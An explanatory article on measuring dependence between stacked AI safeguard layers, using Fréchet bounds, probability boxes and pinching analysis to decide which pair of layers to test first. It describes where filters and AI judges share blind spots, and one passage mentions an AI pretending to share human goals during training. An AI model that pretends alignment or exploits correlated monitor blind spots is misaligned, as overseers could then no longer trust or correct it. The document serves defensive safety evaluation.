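# Choosing which dependencies between AI safeguards to measure first

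## Why unknown dependence between safeguards widens the risk interval

Companies that deploy AI systems usually use several protections against harm for the same system. These might include a rule filter that looks for forbidden patterns in the text, a classifier that scores content for danger, a second AI model that acts as a judge, and a human reviewer for doubtful cases. Each protection is a safeguard layer, and the layers that protect one system form a stack. Engineers call this approach defense in depth, and the nuclear industry used it long before anyone applied it to AI.

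The usual argument for stacking safeguards multiplies their solo miss rates, the share of harmful cases that each layer fails to stop when tested alone. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied gates that check an AI agent's actions, such as deleting a database, before they run. On a collection of harmful actions, a rule filter missed 13.4% and one AI judge missed 10.5%, so by multiplication only about 1.4% should slip past both. This product equals the joint miss rate, the share that both layers let through, only if the layers are independent, meaning that a miss by one leaves the chance of a miss by the other unchanged. Any departure from the product, upward or downward, is dependence, and solo tests can't measure it. The product was nearly right for Yang's filter and judge but far too low for pairs of AI judges.

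### What two solo miss rates allow

Suppose that layers A and B each miss 10% of harmful cases, or 100 out of 1,000. If the layers are independent, B misses a tenth of the 100 cases that A missed, so 10 cases, or 1%, get through both. If B misses exactly the same cases as A, 100 get through and B adds no protection. If their misses don't overlap at all, none get through. Any overlap in between is also possible, and testing each layer alone can't distinguish these possibilities. Someone who knows only the solo miss rates can therefore conclude only that the risk is between 0% and 10%. This range is the risk interval, and its width is 10 percentage points.

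The same reasoning works for any two layers. Write p₁ and p₂ for the solo miss rates and p₁₂ for the joint miss rate. The cases that both layers miss are among the cases that A misses and also among those that B misses, so p₁₂ cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂. For the lower end, count the cases that at least one layer misses. Their share is p₁ + p₂ − p₁₂, because adding the solo miss rates counts the shared misses twice. No share can exceed 1, so p₁₂ must be at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, and it cannot be negative either. Together:

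max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ p₁₂ ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The Fréchet bounds limit how often two layers can both miss, given each layer's miss rate. Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that they are the tightest bounds possible without information about dependence. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) offers a way to see why. Each layer's misses can be drawn as a movable patch inside a square of area 1, so that the overlap shows the cases both layers miss. The overlap is largest when the smaller patch lies wholly inside the larger one, and smallest when the patches are as far apart as the square permits. Good layers have patches small enough to avoid any overlap, but two layers that each miss 60% of cases must both miss at least 20%.

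For n layers that must all fail before harm gets through, the bounds become

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ smallest p

Adding a layer lowers the upper end of the interval only if the new layer is less likely to fail than every existing one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they coincide perfectly. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for deciding whether an AI system may operate, requires using the bounds for any two controls unless someone has demonstrated the controls' independence.

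The formula for n layers assumes that harm gets through only if every layer misses it, which isn't true of many stacks. For example, if a human reviewer sees only the cases that an AI judge escalates, harm gets through whenever the rule filter and the judge both miss it. The filter and the judge then form a failure path, a set of layers whose joint failure lets the harm through. Engineers call this a "cut set" in fault tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine. A stack may have several failure paths, and the bounds apply to each.

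### Ignorance and chance

A wide risk interval reflects a lack of knowledge about the risk, not fluctuation in it. Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, distinguish lack of knowledge from variability, which is real fluctuation between occasions or cases. More measurement can reduce a lack of knowledge, but it generally cannot reduce variability, only describe it better. A stack involves both. Even an operator who knew that the joint miss rate was exactly 3% could not predict how many harmful cases would get through next week. But the rate has one value for a fixed stack and a fixed mix of cases, and an operator who does not know it could estimate it by running both layers over the same cases.

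A risk interval of 0% to 10% gives no reason to treat all values in it as equally likely and report the middle, 5%. Ferson and Siegrist argue against this habit with a puzzle that asks for the sum of two quantities, one somewhere between 2 and 4 and the other between 3 and 5. When someone put this to a mailing list of risk analysts, half of those who replied spread the probability evenly over each range and concluded that the sum was most likely near 7. The rest answered only that it was between 5 and 9. Ferson and Siegrist side with the second group because nothing in the puzzle makes 7 more likely than 5, though they admit that some probabilists object strongly.

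When ignorance and chance occur together, analysts can use a p-box (probability box), a pair of cumulative distribution curves that enclose every distribution consistent with the evidence. For harmful cases that get through in a month, the graph shows the number of cases along the bottom and the chance of that many or fewer up the side. If 100 unrelated harmful cases arrive each month, the joint miss rate might lie anywhere between 0% and 10%. At 0% nothing gets through, so the left-hand curve jumps straight to the top at zero. At 10% the count averages ten but varies by chance, so the right-hand curve climbs gradually, mostly between 4 and 16. The gap between the curves represents ignorance, and their slope represents chance. If a perfect measurement put the joint miss rate at 5%, the two curves would merge into one, which would still slope because the monthly count would still vary. Analysts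 need only an interval to describe the joint miss rate itself, without this monthly variation.

### Three ways to state one dependence

Once the solo miss rates of two layers are known, a single number fully describes their dependence. People quote that number in three forms, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose layer A misses 10% of harmful cases and layer B misses 20%. Of 1,000 harmful cases, A misses 100 and B misses 200. If both miss 50 of the same cases, the joint miss rate is 5%, compared with 2% if their misses were independent.

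The conditional miss rate is the share of one layer's misses that another layer also misses. Of A's 100 misses, B also misses 50, so B's miss rate given a miss by A is 5% / 10% = 50%. A's miss rate given a miss by B is 5% / 20% = 25%. Because the two rates can differ, a conditional miss rate can be interpreted only if we know which layer's misses it is based on.

The last form is φ (phi), the ordinary correlation coefficient, computed on a list in which each case scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch:

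φ = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Here φ = (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.12 = 0.25. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), which proposes a control architecture for high-risk AI, gives the same relation solved for the joint miss rate: p₁₂ = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)). In this example, the joint miss rate is 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.05.

| Overlap of the misses | Joint miss rate | B's miss rate when A missed | A's miss rate when B missed | φ |
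|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (lower Fréchet bound) | 0% | 0% | 0% | −0.17 |
| Independence | 2% | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| The example | 5% | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Complete (upper Fréchet bound) | 10% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |

The bottom row shows why φ needs careful interpretation. Every case that A misses also gets past B, so B adds no protection to A, yet φ is only 0.67. It can reach 1 only when the two solo miss rates are equal. Ferson and colleagues calculate that φ can range only from −0.339 to 0.831 for events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, and they show that setting φ = −1 in the formula gives a negative probability. Yang therefore reports each φ beside the highest value that the two solo miss rates allow.

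A modest φ also raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are good. If two layers each miss 10%, a φ of 0.25 gives a joint miss rate of 3.25%, about three times the product of their individual miss rates. If each misses 1%, the same φ gives 0.26%, about 26 times the product. The second layer then cuts the risk by a factor of about four, instead of the factor of 100 expected if the layers were independent.

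### Why layers miss the same cases

The most obvious cause of dependence is a shared component, and Eslamimehr lists training data, base models, infrastructure and policy taxonomies (the catalogs of what counts as forbidden). Two judges fine-tuned from the same base model may inherit the same blind spot, and two classifiers on one server go down in the same outage. Eslamimehr also bounds the effect of such a common cause. If the probability that some event disables all the layers at once is at most γ, and the layers are otherwise independent, the joint miss rate is at most γ + (1 − γ) × the product of the solo miss rates. For three layers that each miss 10%, with γ at 1%, this bound is 1.1%, compared with 0.1% from the product alone. Adding more layers cannot bring the bound below 1%.

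Buying layers from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models from the same provider or with the same base architecture made more similar errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when provider and architecture differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. As a possible explanation, it conjectures that all three companies train on much of the same public internet. Forecasting questions are not attacks on a safeguard, but shared training data would affect AI judges too.

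Layers can also fail together when they share nothing, because some cases are hard for everyone. The classic evidence is a 1980s software experiment that Knight and Leveson describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to one specification without discussing the work, and each program was run on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But more than one program failed on 1,255 of the cases, when we would expect about 126 from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle geometry errors that several students had made separately.

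*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains a model by Eckhardt and Lee that accounts for this. In the model, each case has a difficulty, which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately written programs fail independently on any given case, so the chance that both fail on it is the difficulty squared. Averaged over all cases, the chance that both fail equals the square of the average difficulty, which would be the whole result if their failures were independent overall, plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless all cases are equally hard.

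Suppose that four fifths of harmful cases are easy and each of two safeguard layers misses 2.5% of them, while the remaining fifth are hard and each layer misses 40%. Each layer alone then misses 10% of all harmful cases. Even if the layers share no component and are independent within each group of cases, their joint miss rate is 0.8 × 0.0625% + 0.2 × 16% = 3.25%, rather than the 1% that overall independence would give. The gap can be far larger. In a small invented example by Littlewood and colleagues, assuming independence understates the joint failure probability by a factor of 110. Layers that work in different ways can avoid part of this effect, because odd spelling that defeats a rule filter may not affect an AI judge. A later model by Littlewood and Miller accounts for this by letting the difficulty of each case depend on how the program was built.

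Dung and Mai examine which weaknesses are shared among seven methods for training AI systems to behave well. They compare the methods on seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. For example, an AI might pretend to share human goals during training, or a task's results might be about as hard to check as to produce. Three of the methods share five of the seven failure modes, largely because they rely on the same training pipeline. These are reinforcement learning from human feedback, its variant with feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Debate between AI systems and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity directly, complement each other much better. Dung and Mai list only one failure mode for both, dangerous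 generalization from training. They conclude that a method whose failures differ from those of the rest is often more valuable than one that fails less frequently.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than tests. For one method, iterated amplification, a mark in their grid contradicts the accompanying text. More fundamentally, a mark for a shared failure mode cannot be turned into a joint miss rate, because two methods that share a weakness may fail on 5% or 95% of the same cases.

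All these causes make it likely that safeguards fail together more often than independence predicts. An operator who accepts this can raise the lower end of the interval to the product of the individual miss rates. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, the interval then runs from 1% to 10% instead of 0% to 10%. The operator can remove the remaining width only by measuring the dependence.

A stack of n layers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means three pairs for three layers, ten for five and 45 for ten. If every layer is software that is cheap to run, one set of cases can measure all the pairs at once. Yang did this with 560 harmful actions, one rule layer and four AI judges, but that stack had no human reviewer, who would have had to read every case. Rare joint misses also take many trials to measure. By Srivastava's figures, showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995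 trials with no failures. Operators with limited time and money may therefore have to choose which pairs to measure. Measuring one pair can help a whole stack, since three layers can never all miss more often than any two of them do, but some pairs will narrow the risk interval a great deal and others hardly at all. Probability bounds analysis, the field that developed calculation with p-boxes, has a method called pinching for comparing pairs in advance. It sets one unknown dependence to an assumed value and calculates how far the interval shrinks.

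## How pinching estimates the value of removing one uncertainty

Ferson and Tucker (2006), in *Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, present pinching as a way to decide what to study next. They accept that analysts can't measure the value of information before collecting it, but analysts can predict it by calculating how much less uncertain a result would be if one input were better known. *Global sensitivity analysis in the context of imprecise probabilities (p-boxes)* (2017) also credits Oberguggenberger and Fellin, who wrote about pinching in 2005. Ferson and Tucker's report matters most here because it applies pinching to unknown dependence as well as to unknown quantities.

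### The calculation

The analyst first computes the result with all the uncertainty in place. Next, the analyst replaces one input by a more certain version of it, leaves the other inputs alone and computes the result again. The value of learning about that input is the percentage by which the uncertainty fell:

reduction = 100 × (1 − unc(R) / unc(T)) %

Here T is the original result, R is the result after the pinch, and unc is a measure of how uncertain a result is. The analyst restores each input before pinching the next, then ranks the inputs by how much pinching each one reduced the uncertainty.

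Ferson and Tucker mostly measure uncertainty by the area between the two curves of a p-box, though they discuss several other measures. For an interval, this area equals the width, because the two curves are vertical steps from 0 to 1, one at each end, and the area between them is a rectangle of height 1. If a pinch narrows a risk interval from 0%–10% to 2%–6%, the width falls from 10 percentage points to 4, a 60% reduction.

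The new bounds always lie inside the old ones if the evidence allows the assumed value, because the original calculation already covered every permitted value of the input. An exactly computed reduction is therefore never negative. Variance, the usual measure of spread in statistics, can increase when an input is fixed. For example, if a result is the product of two quantities, fixing one at an unusually high value can make the product vary more.

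The reductions for different inputs can add up to more or less than 100%, because they are not shares of a total. An operator also can't tell from them whether the result will be high or low. If a pinch narrows a risk interval by 60%, that figure is a forecast of how much the operator would know, and it depends on what the operator assumed.

### Four ways to pinch

Ferson and Tucker list four ways to make an input more certain, which differ in whether they remove ignorance, real variation or both. For example, a human reviewer's miss rate may change from day to day with workload and fatigue, and an operator may know neither its average nor how much it changes.

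The operator could pinch the rate to a point, such as 10% every day, which removes both the ignorance and the variation. If the rate varies, measurement can't make it constant, so the pinch describes an intervention, such as fixing the workload. Ferson and Tucker consider such pinches useful for planning repairs or designing products.

The operator could instead pinch the rate to a precise distribution, which gives exactly how often the reviewer has a 5% day, a 10% day and so on. This removes the ignorance but keeps the variation. It comes closest to what a thorough study would deliver, and Ferson and Tucker recommend removing only ignorance when the purpose is to plan measurements.

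A pinch to an interval without variability does the opposite. It assumes that the reviewer's rate is the same every day but leaves open what that rate is. This pinch is possible only if a constant is consistent with everything already known. In one of Ferson and Tucker's examples, a quantity lies between 4 and 7 and has a mean between 5 and 6. A constant equals its own mean, so if the quantity doesn't vary, it must lie between 5 and 6. When they add this quantity to another uncertain one, the pinch shrinks the area for the sum by about 32%.

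Finally, the operator could replace the input with a less uncertain one, for example by narrowing the range for the average miss rate from 5%–15% to 8%–12%. The point, the precise distribution and the interval without variability are extreme cases of this. Ferson and Tucker also include pinching a dependence in this category. The analyst starts by allowing every joint distribution that fits the separate distributions of two inputs, then keeps only those with one particular dependence.

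Some of these distinctions disappear for two safeguard layers, because their joint miss rate does not vary. If the solo miss rates are known, an operator who assumes a joint miss rate of 3% removes all ignorance about that pair.

### Pinching the dependence in a sum

Ferson and Tucker illustrate this by adding two quantities, A and B. A has a uniform distribution, but the bottom of its range could be anywhere from 4 to 5 and the top anywhere from 5 to 6. B follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that could be anywhere from 8 to 9. The area between the bounds on their sum is 2.12 if A and B are independent and 3.05 if their dependence is unknown.

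The dependence has this effect even though it can't change the sum's average. If high values of A tend to come with high values of B, the extremes reinforce each other and the sum spreads out. The sum bunches around its average if high values of A tend to come with low values of B, because they partly cancel. Without knowing which is true, we need bounds that cover both possibilities.

Suppose an analyst starts without knowing the dependence and pinches it to independence. The area falls from 3.05 to 2.12, a reduction of 100 × (1 − 2.12/3.05) = 30.5%. Pinching A to one precise uniform distribution, while leaving the dependence unknown, reduces the area by 32.8%, and so does pinching B to one precise bell curve. Learning how the two quantities are related would therefore reduce the uncertainty nearly as much as learning the exact distribution of either. An analyst who had assumed independence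 could not have discovered this, because they would not have listed the dependence as something to study.

| What the analyst pinches | Reduction if A and B are independent (area 2.12) | Reduction if their dependence is unknown (area 3.05) |
|---|---|---|
| A, to a precise distribution | 47.1% | 32.8% |
| B, to a precise distribution | 47.2% | 32.8% |
| A, to a point | 50.4% | 65.5% |
| B, to a point | 52.4% | 66.9% |
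| The dependence, to independence | – | 30.5% |

The table also shows that the value of studying A depends on what else the analyst does not know. A precise distribution for A removes about one unit of area in either column, which is nearly half of the 2.12 in one but only a third of the 3.05 in the other.

Pinching A to a point, by contrast, becomes more valuable when the dependence between A and B is unknown, because it removes uncertainty about both A's value and that dependence. A constant can't vary with B, so the dependence no longer matters once A is fixed.

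This bonus does not apply to a safeguard layer's solo miss rate, because even an exact rate does not determine how much the layer's misses overlap with another layer's. Only a layer that missed everything or nothing would act like a constant.

For that reason, dependence can matter far more in a stack than in Ferson and Tucker's sum. Suppose that two layers must both miss a case for harm to get through, and that the operator knows only that each solo miss rate is between 8% and 12%. If the dependence is unknown, the Fréchet bounds put the joint miss rate between 0% and 12%. Pinching one solo miss rate to 10% lowers the upper end to 10%, which narrows the range by 17%. Pinching the dependence to independence gives a range from 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% to 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44%, which is 93% narrower than the original range. The 93% depends partly on assuming independence. If the misses were assumed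 to overlap as far as possible, the joint miss rate would be between 8% and 12%, and the range would narrow by 67%. Under either assumption, the operator would learn much more from testing the layers together than from testing one layer alone again.

Ferson and Tucker's areas are slightly too large. When one curve lies entirely to the left of another, the area between them equals the difference between their means. Under independence, the lowest possible mean of the sum is 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 and the highest is 5.5 + 9 = 14.5, so the area should be exactly 2, not 2.12. The excess probably comes from the software, which replaces smooth curves with steps and rounds them outward so that the bounds still enclose the true curves. With exact areas, pinching A or B to a precise distribution under independence would give a reduction of 50% instead of 47%. An error of this size doesn't matter when the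 reductions are far apart, but it could change the ranking when they are close.

### A dike with six uncertain inputs

Ferson and Tucker's larger example concerns the stone blocks that protect a sea dike from waves. Engineers judge the protection by its strength minus the stress on it:

Z = ΔD − H tan α / (cos α · M√s)

The protection fails if Z is negative. Δ is the relative density of the blocks, D their thickness and α the slope of the dike. H is the wave height and s the wave steepness. M is a model factor, which the engineers added because they did not fully trust the formula. For Δ, D, α and M, the analysts have only a range. Wave height and steepness vary with the weather. The analysts know the shapes of these two distributions but have only ranges for their parameters.

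Ferson and Tucker treat all six inputs as independent and find that the chance of failure is between 0 and 0.044. A conventional simulation, which treats every value in a range as equally likely, gives 0.0000141. The upper bound is about 3,000 times higher because it allows for several inputs being at the bad ends of their ranges at once.

They then pinch each input in turn, using the middle of the range for the four inputs that have only a range and a typical distribution for the other two. The reductions are in the area between the bounds on Z.

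| Input | What the analysts know | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Model factor, M | Between 3.0 and 5.2 | 53% |
| Wave height, H | Shape of the distribution, ranges for its parameters | 23% |
| Block thickness, D | Between 0.68 and 0.72 meters | 10% |
| Slope, α | Tangent between 0.32 and 0.34 | 6.5% |
| Block density, Δ | Between 1.60 and 1.65 | 5.5% |
| Wave steepness, s | Shape of the distribution, ranges for its parameters | 3.6% |

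The model factor comes first because its range is wide and it divides the whole stress term. At M = 3.0 the stress is 73% higher than at M = 5.2. The top three inputs stay in the same order whatever permitted values the analysts assume, but the order of the bottom three depends on those values.

A more traditional sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the result changes when an input moves by a small amount, would have ranked wave steepness first instead. But steepness is around 0.04, so it never changes by a whole unit. Most of its variation is also real variation between storms, which would remain even if its distribution were known precisely. The model factor has a much smaller effect per unit, but the analysts know it so poorly that it accounts for most of the uncertainty a study could remove. A researcher deciding what to measure would therefore choose a different input from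 an engineer deciding what to change.

All the reductions in the table assume that the inputs are independent. When Ferson and Tucker make no assumption about dependence, the upper bound on the chance of failure rises from 0.044 to about 0.24. They do not rank the dependences, but their figures are enough to identify the important one.

Six inputs form 15 pairs. Ferson and colleagues had pointed out two years earlier that dependence usually doesn't affect a calculation with two inputs if the analyst knows only a range for one of them, because the bounds already allow every combination. That point eliminates every pair that includes Δ, D, α or M, leaving only the pair of wave height and steepness.

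A short calculation supports this. With the four ranges at their worst ends, the protection fails when the wave height H exceeds about 9.09√s, where s is the wave steepness. Failure therefore requires either a steepness below 0.032 or a wave height above 9.09 × √0.032 ≈ 1.63 meters. Under the worst permitted distributions, these events have probabilities of about 0.12 and 0.11, so the chance of failure can't exceed their sum, 0.23, whatever the dependence between them. This bound is close to Ferson and Tucker's 0.24, and changing the thresholds slightly does not lower it noticeably.

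So one pair out of 15 accounts for almost all of the rise. Pinching it to independence would narrow the interval for the chance of failure from 0–0.24 to 0–0.044, a reduction of about 80%. This 80% isn't directly comparable with the 53% for the model factor, which starts from independence and measures the uncertainty about Z instead of the chance that Z is negative. But the pair clearly deserves study, especially because independence is doubtful here. Steepness is wave height divided by wavelength, and the dangerous combination of high waves and low steepness means long swells.

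### Dropping assumptions one at a time

The dike formula is simple enough to analyze by hand, but many risk models are black boxes, programs that analysts can run without being able to use their inner workings in the calculation. Ferson and Tucker doubted in 2006 that the sampling methods then available for black boxes could handle unknown dependence. *Probability bound analysis* (Iskandar, 2020) applied p-boxes to black-box models of medical decisions but assumed independent inputs. A June 2026 extension of this method removes the independence assumption.

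The extension cuts the distribution of each input into 20 slices of equal probability. With four inputs this gives 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, and for each one the program finds the lowest and highest result the model can produce. If the dependence between inputs is known, it determines the probability of each combination. If it is unknown, the program searches for the assignment of probability that makes a bad result most or least likely, while keeping each slice's total at 5%. This search is a linear program, a standard optimization problem that computers can solve exactly.

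The test case is a model of imported livestock inspection from *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (Troffaes and Gosling, 2011). Inspectors test some of the 250 animals in a herd. If any animal tests positive, they destroy the whole herd, which costs 100,000. If an infected herd passes, the resulting outbreak costs around 10 million.

The 2026 version assumes ten tests per herd and treats four inputs as uncertain, grouped into two blocks. One block contains the probability that an animal is infected and the cost of an outbreak, both known only through p-boxes. The other contains the test's sensitivity, the chance that it detects an infected animal, and its specificity, the chance that it clears a healthy one. Sensitivity and specificity have precise distributions with averages of 0.85 and 0.90, respectively.

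The extension compares eleven scenarios with different assumptions about dependence. The table gives eight of them, with the upper bound on the probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million. "Specified" means that the analyst assumes a particular correlation pattern. The lower bound is 0 in every scenario, so the upper bound is also the width of the interval.

| Scenario | Infection and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the blocks | Upper bound |
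|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | Independent | Independent | 0.477 |
| 3 | Unknown | Independent | Independent | 0.502 |
| 4 | Independent | Specified | Independent | 0.475 |
| 5 | Independent | Unknown | Independent | 0.475 |
| 7 | Specified | Unknown | Independent | 0.462 |
| 8 | Unknown | Specified | Independent | 0.500 |
| 9 | Unknown | Unknown | Independent | 0.500 |
| 10 | Independent | Specified | Unknown | 0.525 |

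Dropping the assumption that infection and outbreak cost are independent raises the bound from 0.477 to 0.502, because herds with a high risk of infection may now also be the ones that would cause the most expensive outbreaks. Dropping independence between the two blocks has about twice the effect, raising the bound from 0.475 in Scenario 4 to 0.525 in Scenario 10. Scenario 4 is the right comparison because it makes the same assumptions within the blocks as Scenario 10.

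The dependence between sensitivity and specificity hardly matters, because sensitivity has little effect on the loss. Inspectors test only ten of 250 animals, so 96% of infected animals are never tested. Specificity has a large effect. At a specificity of 0.90, ten healthy animals all test negative only 35% of the time, and the many false alarms lead to whole herds being destroyed, including any infected animals that nobody tested. Surprisingly, a more specific test therefore lets more infected herds through. The worst case arises when high specificity coincides with frequent infections and expensive outbreaks, and the dependence between the blocks determines how likely that is.

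A pinching study starts with all the dependences unknown and fixes one, while most of the comparisons above start with the dependences fixed and release one. The two procedures answer different questions, and the effect of a single dependence can differ greatly between them, because what it adds depends on whether the others are already known.

A stack of three layers shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that layers A and B each miss 10% of harmful cases, layer C misses 1%, and harm gets through only if all three miss. If all the layers are independent, the risk is 0.01%. Suppose we then release the independence assumption for one pair, but keep the third layer independent of that pair. If the pair is A and B, they may both miss up to 10% of cases, and C misses 1% of those, so the risk could be as high as 0.1%. If the pair is A and C, they may both miss up to 1%, and B misses 10%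 of those, so the maximum is again 0.1%, as it is for B and C. The three pairs are therefore equally important when judged by releasing assumptions.

Pinching gives a different ranking. With every dependence unknown, the risk is between 0% and 1%, because the stack can't miss more often than C does. If A and B turn out to be independent, 1% of cases get past both of them, but these could be exactly the cases that C misses, so the interval doesn't shrink. If A and C are independent, only 0.1% of cases get past both of them, so the interval shrinks by 90%, to between 0% and 0.1%. An operator who knows none of the dependences and ranks the pairs by releasing assumptions might spend the whole budget on A and B and learn nothing about the upper end of the risk.

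The herd scenarios allow only a partial pinching study. In Scenario 9, the dependence within both blocks is unknown. Specifying it for infection and outbreak cost gives Scenario 7 and narrows the interval from 0.500 to 0.462, a reduction of 7.6%. Specifying it for sensitivity and specificity gives Scenario 8 and changes nothing. But Scenario 9 still assumes that the blocks are independent, and none of the eleven scenarios leaves everything unknown. So the scenarios can't be used to estimate the value of learning the dependence between the blocks, which had the largest effect when released.

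### When a bound moves the wrong way

Two comparisons in the herd table could not occur if the bounds were exact. Dropping the assumption that sensitivity and specificity are independent lowers the upper bound from 0.477 to 0.475 between Scenarios 1 and 5, and from 0.502 to 0.500 between Scenarios 3 and 9. Unknown dependence includes independence as one possibility, so the exact upper bound without the assumption can't be lower than the one with it.

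The use of only 20 slices could well explain the reversals. The method assumes the input could take the worst value in each slice, which Iskandar calls outer discretization, and this makes the bounds too wide. In the herd model, Troffaes and Gosling's loss formula with the published slices gives an upper bound of about 0.476 for Scenario 1, close to the reported 0.477. As the slices get finer, the bound falls to about 0.45. The slicing error is therefore roughly 0.03, which is more than ten times the size of the reversals and larger than the effect of dropping independence between infection and outbreak cost.

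Yet slicing alone can't explain the reversals. If two scenarios use the same slices, the linear program still allows the probability assignment that represents independence, so its bound should be at least as high as the one under independence, however coarse the slices are. The calculations might have used different slices or read the probability at slightly different loss thresholds, or the optimization might have stopped before it reached the worst case. Random sampling could also produce errors of this size, and Iskandar's earlier method used it for inputs with precise distributions. The published description does not show which of these happened.

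The reversals are too small to affect the main comparison. The rise of 0.050 for dependence between the blocks is 25 times their size, and the model's structure gives an independent reason to expect almost no effect from sensitivity and specificity. But a difference of 0.002 in this table is too small to justify ranking one dependence above another.

The same rule provides an easy way to check any pinching study of a stack. If pinching a dependence to a permitted value appears to widen the risk interval, the calculation contains an error, and the operator should find it before spending money on measuring the top-ranked pair.

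## Computing how much one pairwise dependence narrows the risk interval

The dependence between two safeguard layers can be described by one number, their joint miss rate, so pinching it (assuming a more precise value) takes much less work than pinching the dependence between wave height and steepness. If harm gets through only when every layer fails, an operator can do the calculation by hand. Other stacks need a small optimization program. The best pair to measure can change completely if the same layers are arranged so that a different combination of failures lets harm through.

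### When every layer must fail

Suppose an operator knows the joint miss rate q of two layers and the solo miss rates of all the others. Every case that gets through the whole stack is one that the pair missed, so the risk can't exceed q. It also can't exceed the solo miss rate of any layer outside the pair. Therefore:

upper end = the smaller of q and the lowest solo miss rate among the other layers

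The solo miss rates of the two layers in the pair no longer matter, because q is never higher than either. The risk can reach this upper end, since the other layers' misses might overlap with the pair's as much as their sizes allow. The pair acts as one layer with a miss rate of q, and the Fréchet bounds apply to that layer and the rest.

The lower end stays at 0 unless the miss rates are very high. The exception is a two-layer stack, whose risk is q, so the interval shrinks to a point.

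In this example, a rule filter misses 20% of harmful cases, an AI judge misses 10% and a human reviewer misses 5%. All three check every case. If the operator knows nothing about dependence, the risk that all three miss a harmful case is between 0% and 5%, because together they can't miss more often than the reviewer does alone. The table shows how this interval changes when the operator assumes independence for one pair at a time.

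| Pinched pair | Joint miss rate, q | Solo miss rate of the other layer | Risk interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and judge | 2% | 5% | 0%–2% | 60% |
| Filter and reviewer | 1% | 10% | 0%–1% | 80% |
| Judge and reviewer | 0.5% | 20% | 0%–0.5% | 90% |

In every row q is smaller than the other layer's solo miss rate, so q sets the upper end of the interval. The ranking therefore follows the products of the solo miss rates, and the pair of layers with the lowest rates comes first. An operator could have gotten the same order from the solo tests without pinching.

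The ranking contains no information about dependence. Suppose the operator replaces the human reviewer with a second AI judge that also misses 5% and was fine-tuned from the same base model as the first. The two AI judges are much more likely to share blind spots than an AI judge and a human reviewer, but no number in the table changes. The 90% figure applies only if the pair is found to be independent, and the table gives no reason to believe that it is.

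The formula also shows when a measurement would be useless. The filter and the judge could jointly miss anywhere from 0% to 10% of cases. If the operator measures this rate and finds 7%, the interval doesn't shrink, because the reviewer already keeps the risk to 5% or less. A pair that leaves out the best layer helps only if its joint miss rate is lower than that layer's solo miss rate. A pair that includes the best layer lowers the upper end unless the other layer misses everything the best one misses.

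### A linear program for any stack

Many stacks have several failure paths, which the single-path formula doesn't cover. Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, trace the general problem to George Boole, who asked in 1854 what one can conclude about a combination of events from the probabilities of some of them. Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that the tightest possible answer comes from a linear program, which finds the highest or lowest value of a sum whose unknowns must satisfy linear equations or inequalities.

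The unknowns here are the shares of harmful cases that produce each combination of misses and catches. With n layers there are 2ⁿ combinations, so three layers give eight. Write 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, in the order filter, judge, reviewer. Then x₁₁₀ is the share of cases that the filter and the judge miss but the reviewer catches. None of the eight shares can be negative, and they must satisfy four equations:

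x₀₀₀ + x₀₀₁ + x₀₁₀ + x₀₁₁ + x₁₀₀ + x₁₀₁ + x₁₁₀ + x₁₁₁ = 1

x₁₀₀ + x₁₀₁ + x₁₁₀ + x₁₁₁ = 0.20 (filter)

x₀₁₀ + x₀₁₁ + x₁₁₀ + x₁₁₁ = 0.10 (judge)

x₀₀₁ + x₀₁₁ + x₁₀₁ + x₁₁₁ = 0.05 (reviewer)

The risk is the sum of the shares in which harm gets through, which in this stack is just x₁₁₁. The operator solves the program once to minimize the risk and once to maximize it, and gets 0% and 5%.

To pinch a pair, the operator adds one equation and solves both programs again. If the filter and the judge are assumed to be independent, the new equation is x₁₁₀ + x₁₁₁ = 0.02. The operator can also assume a value for φ or a conditional miss rate and convert it into a joint miss rate first. The table shows one worst case before and after the pinch, for 1,000 harmful cases.

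| Which layers miss | Before the pinch | After the pinch |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 20 |
| Filter and judge only | 50 | 0 |
| Filter only | 100 | 180 |
| Judge only | 0 | 80 |
| Reviewer only | 0 | 30 |
| None | 800 | 690 |

In each column, the filter misses 200 cases, the judge 100 and the reviewer 50, exactly as in their solo tests. Before the equation is added, the filter misses every case the judge misses, and the judge misses every case the reviewer misses. The equation rules out this arrangement.

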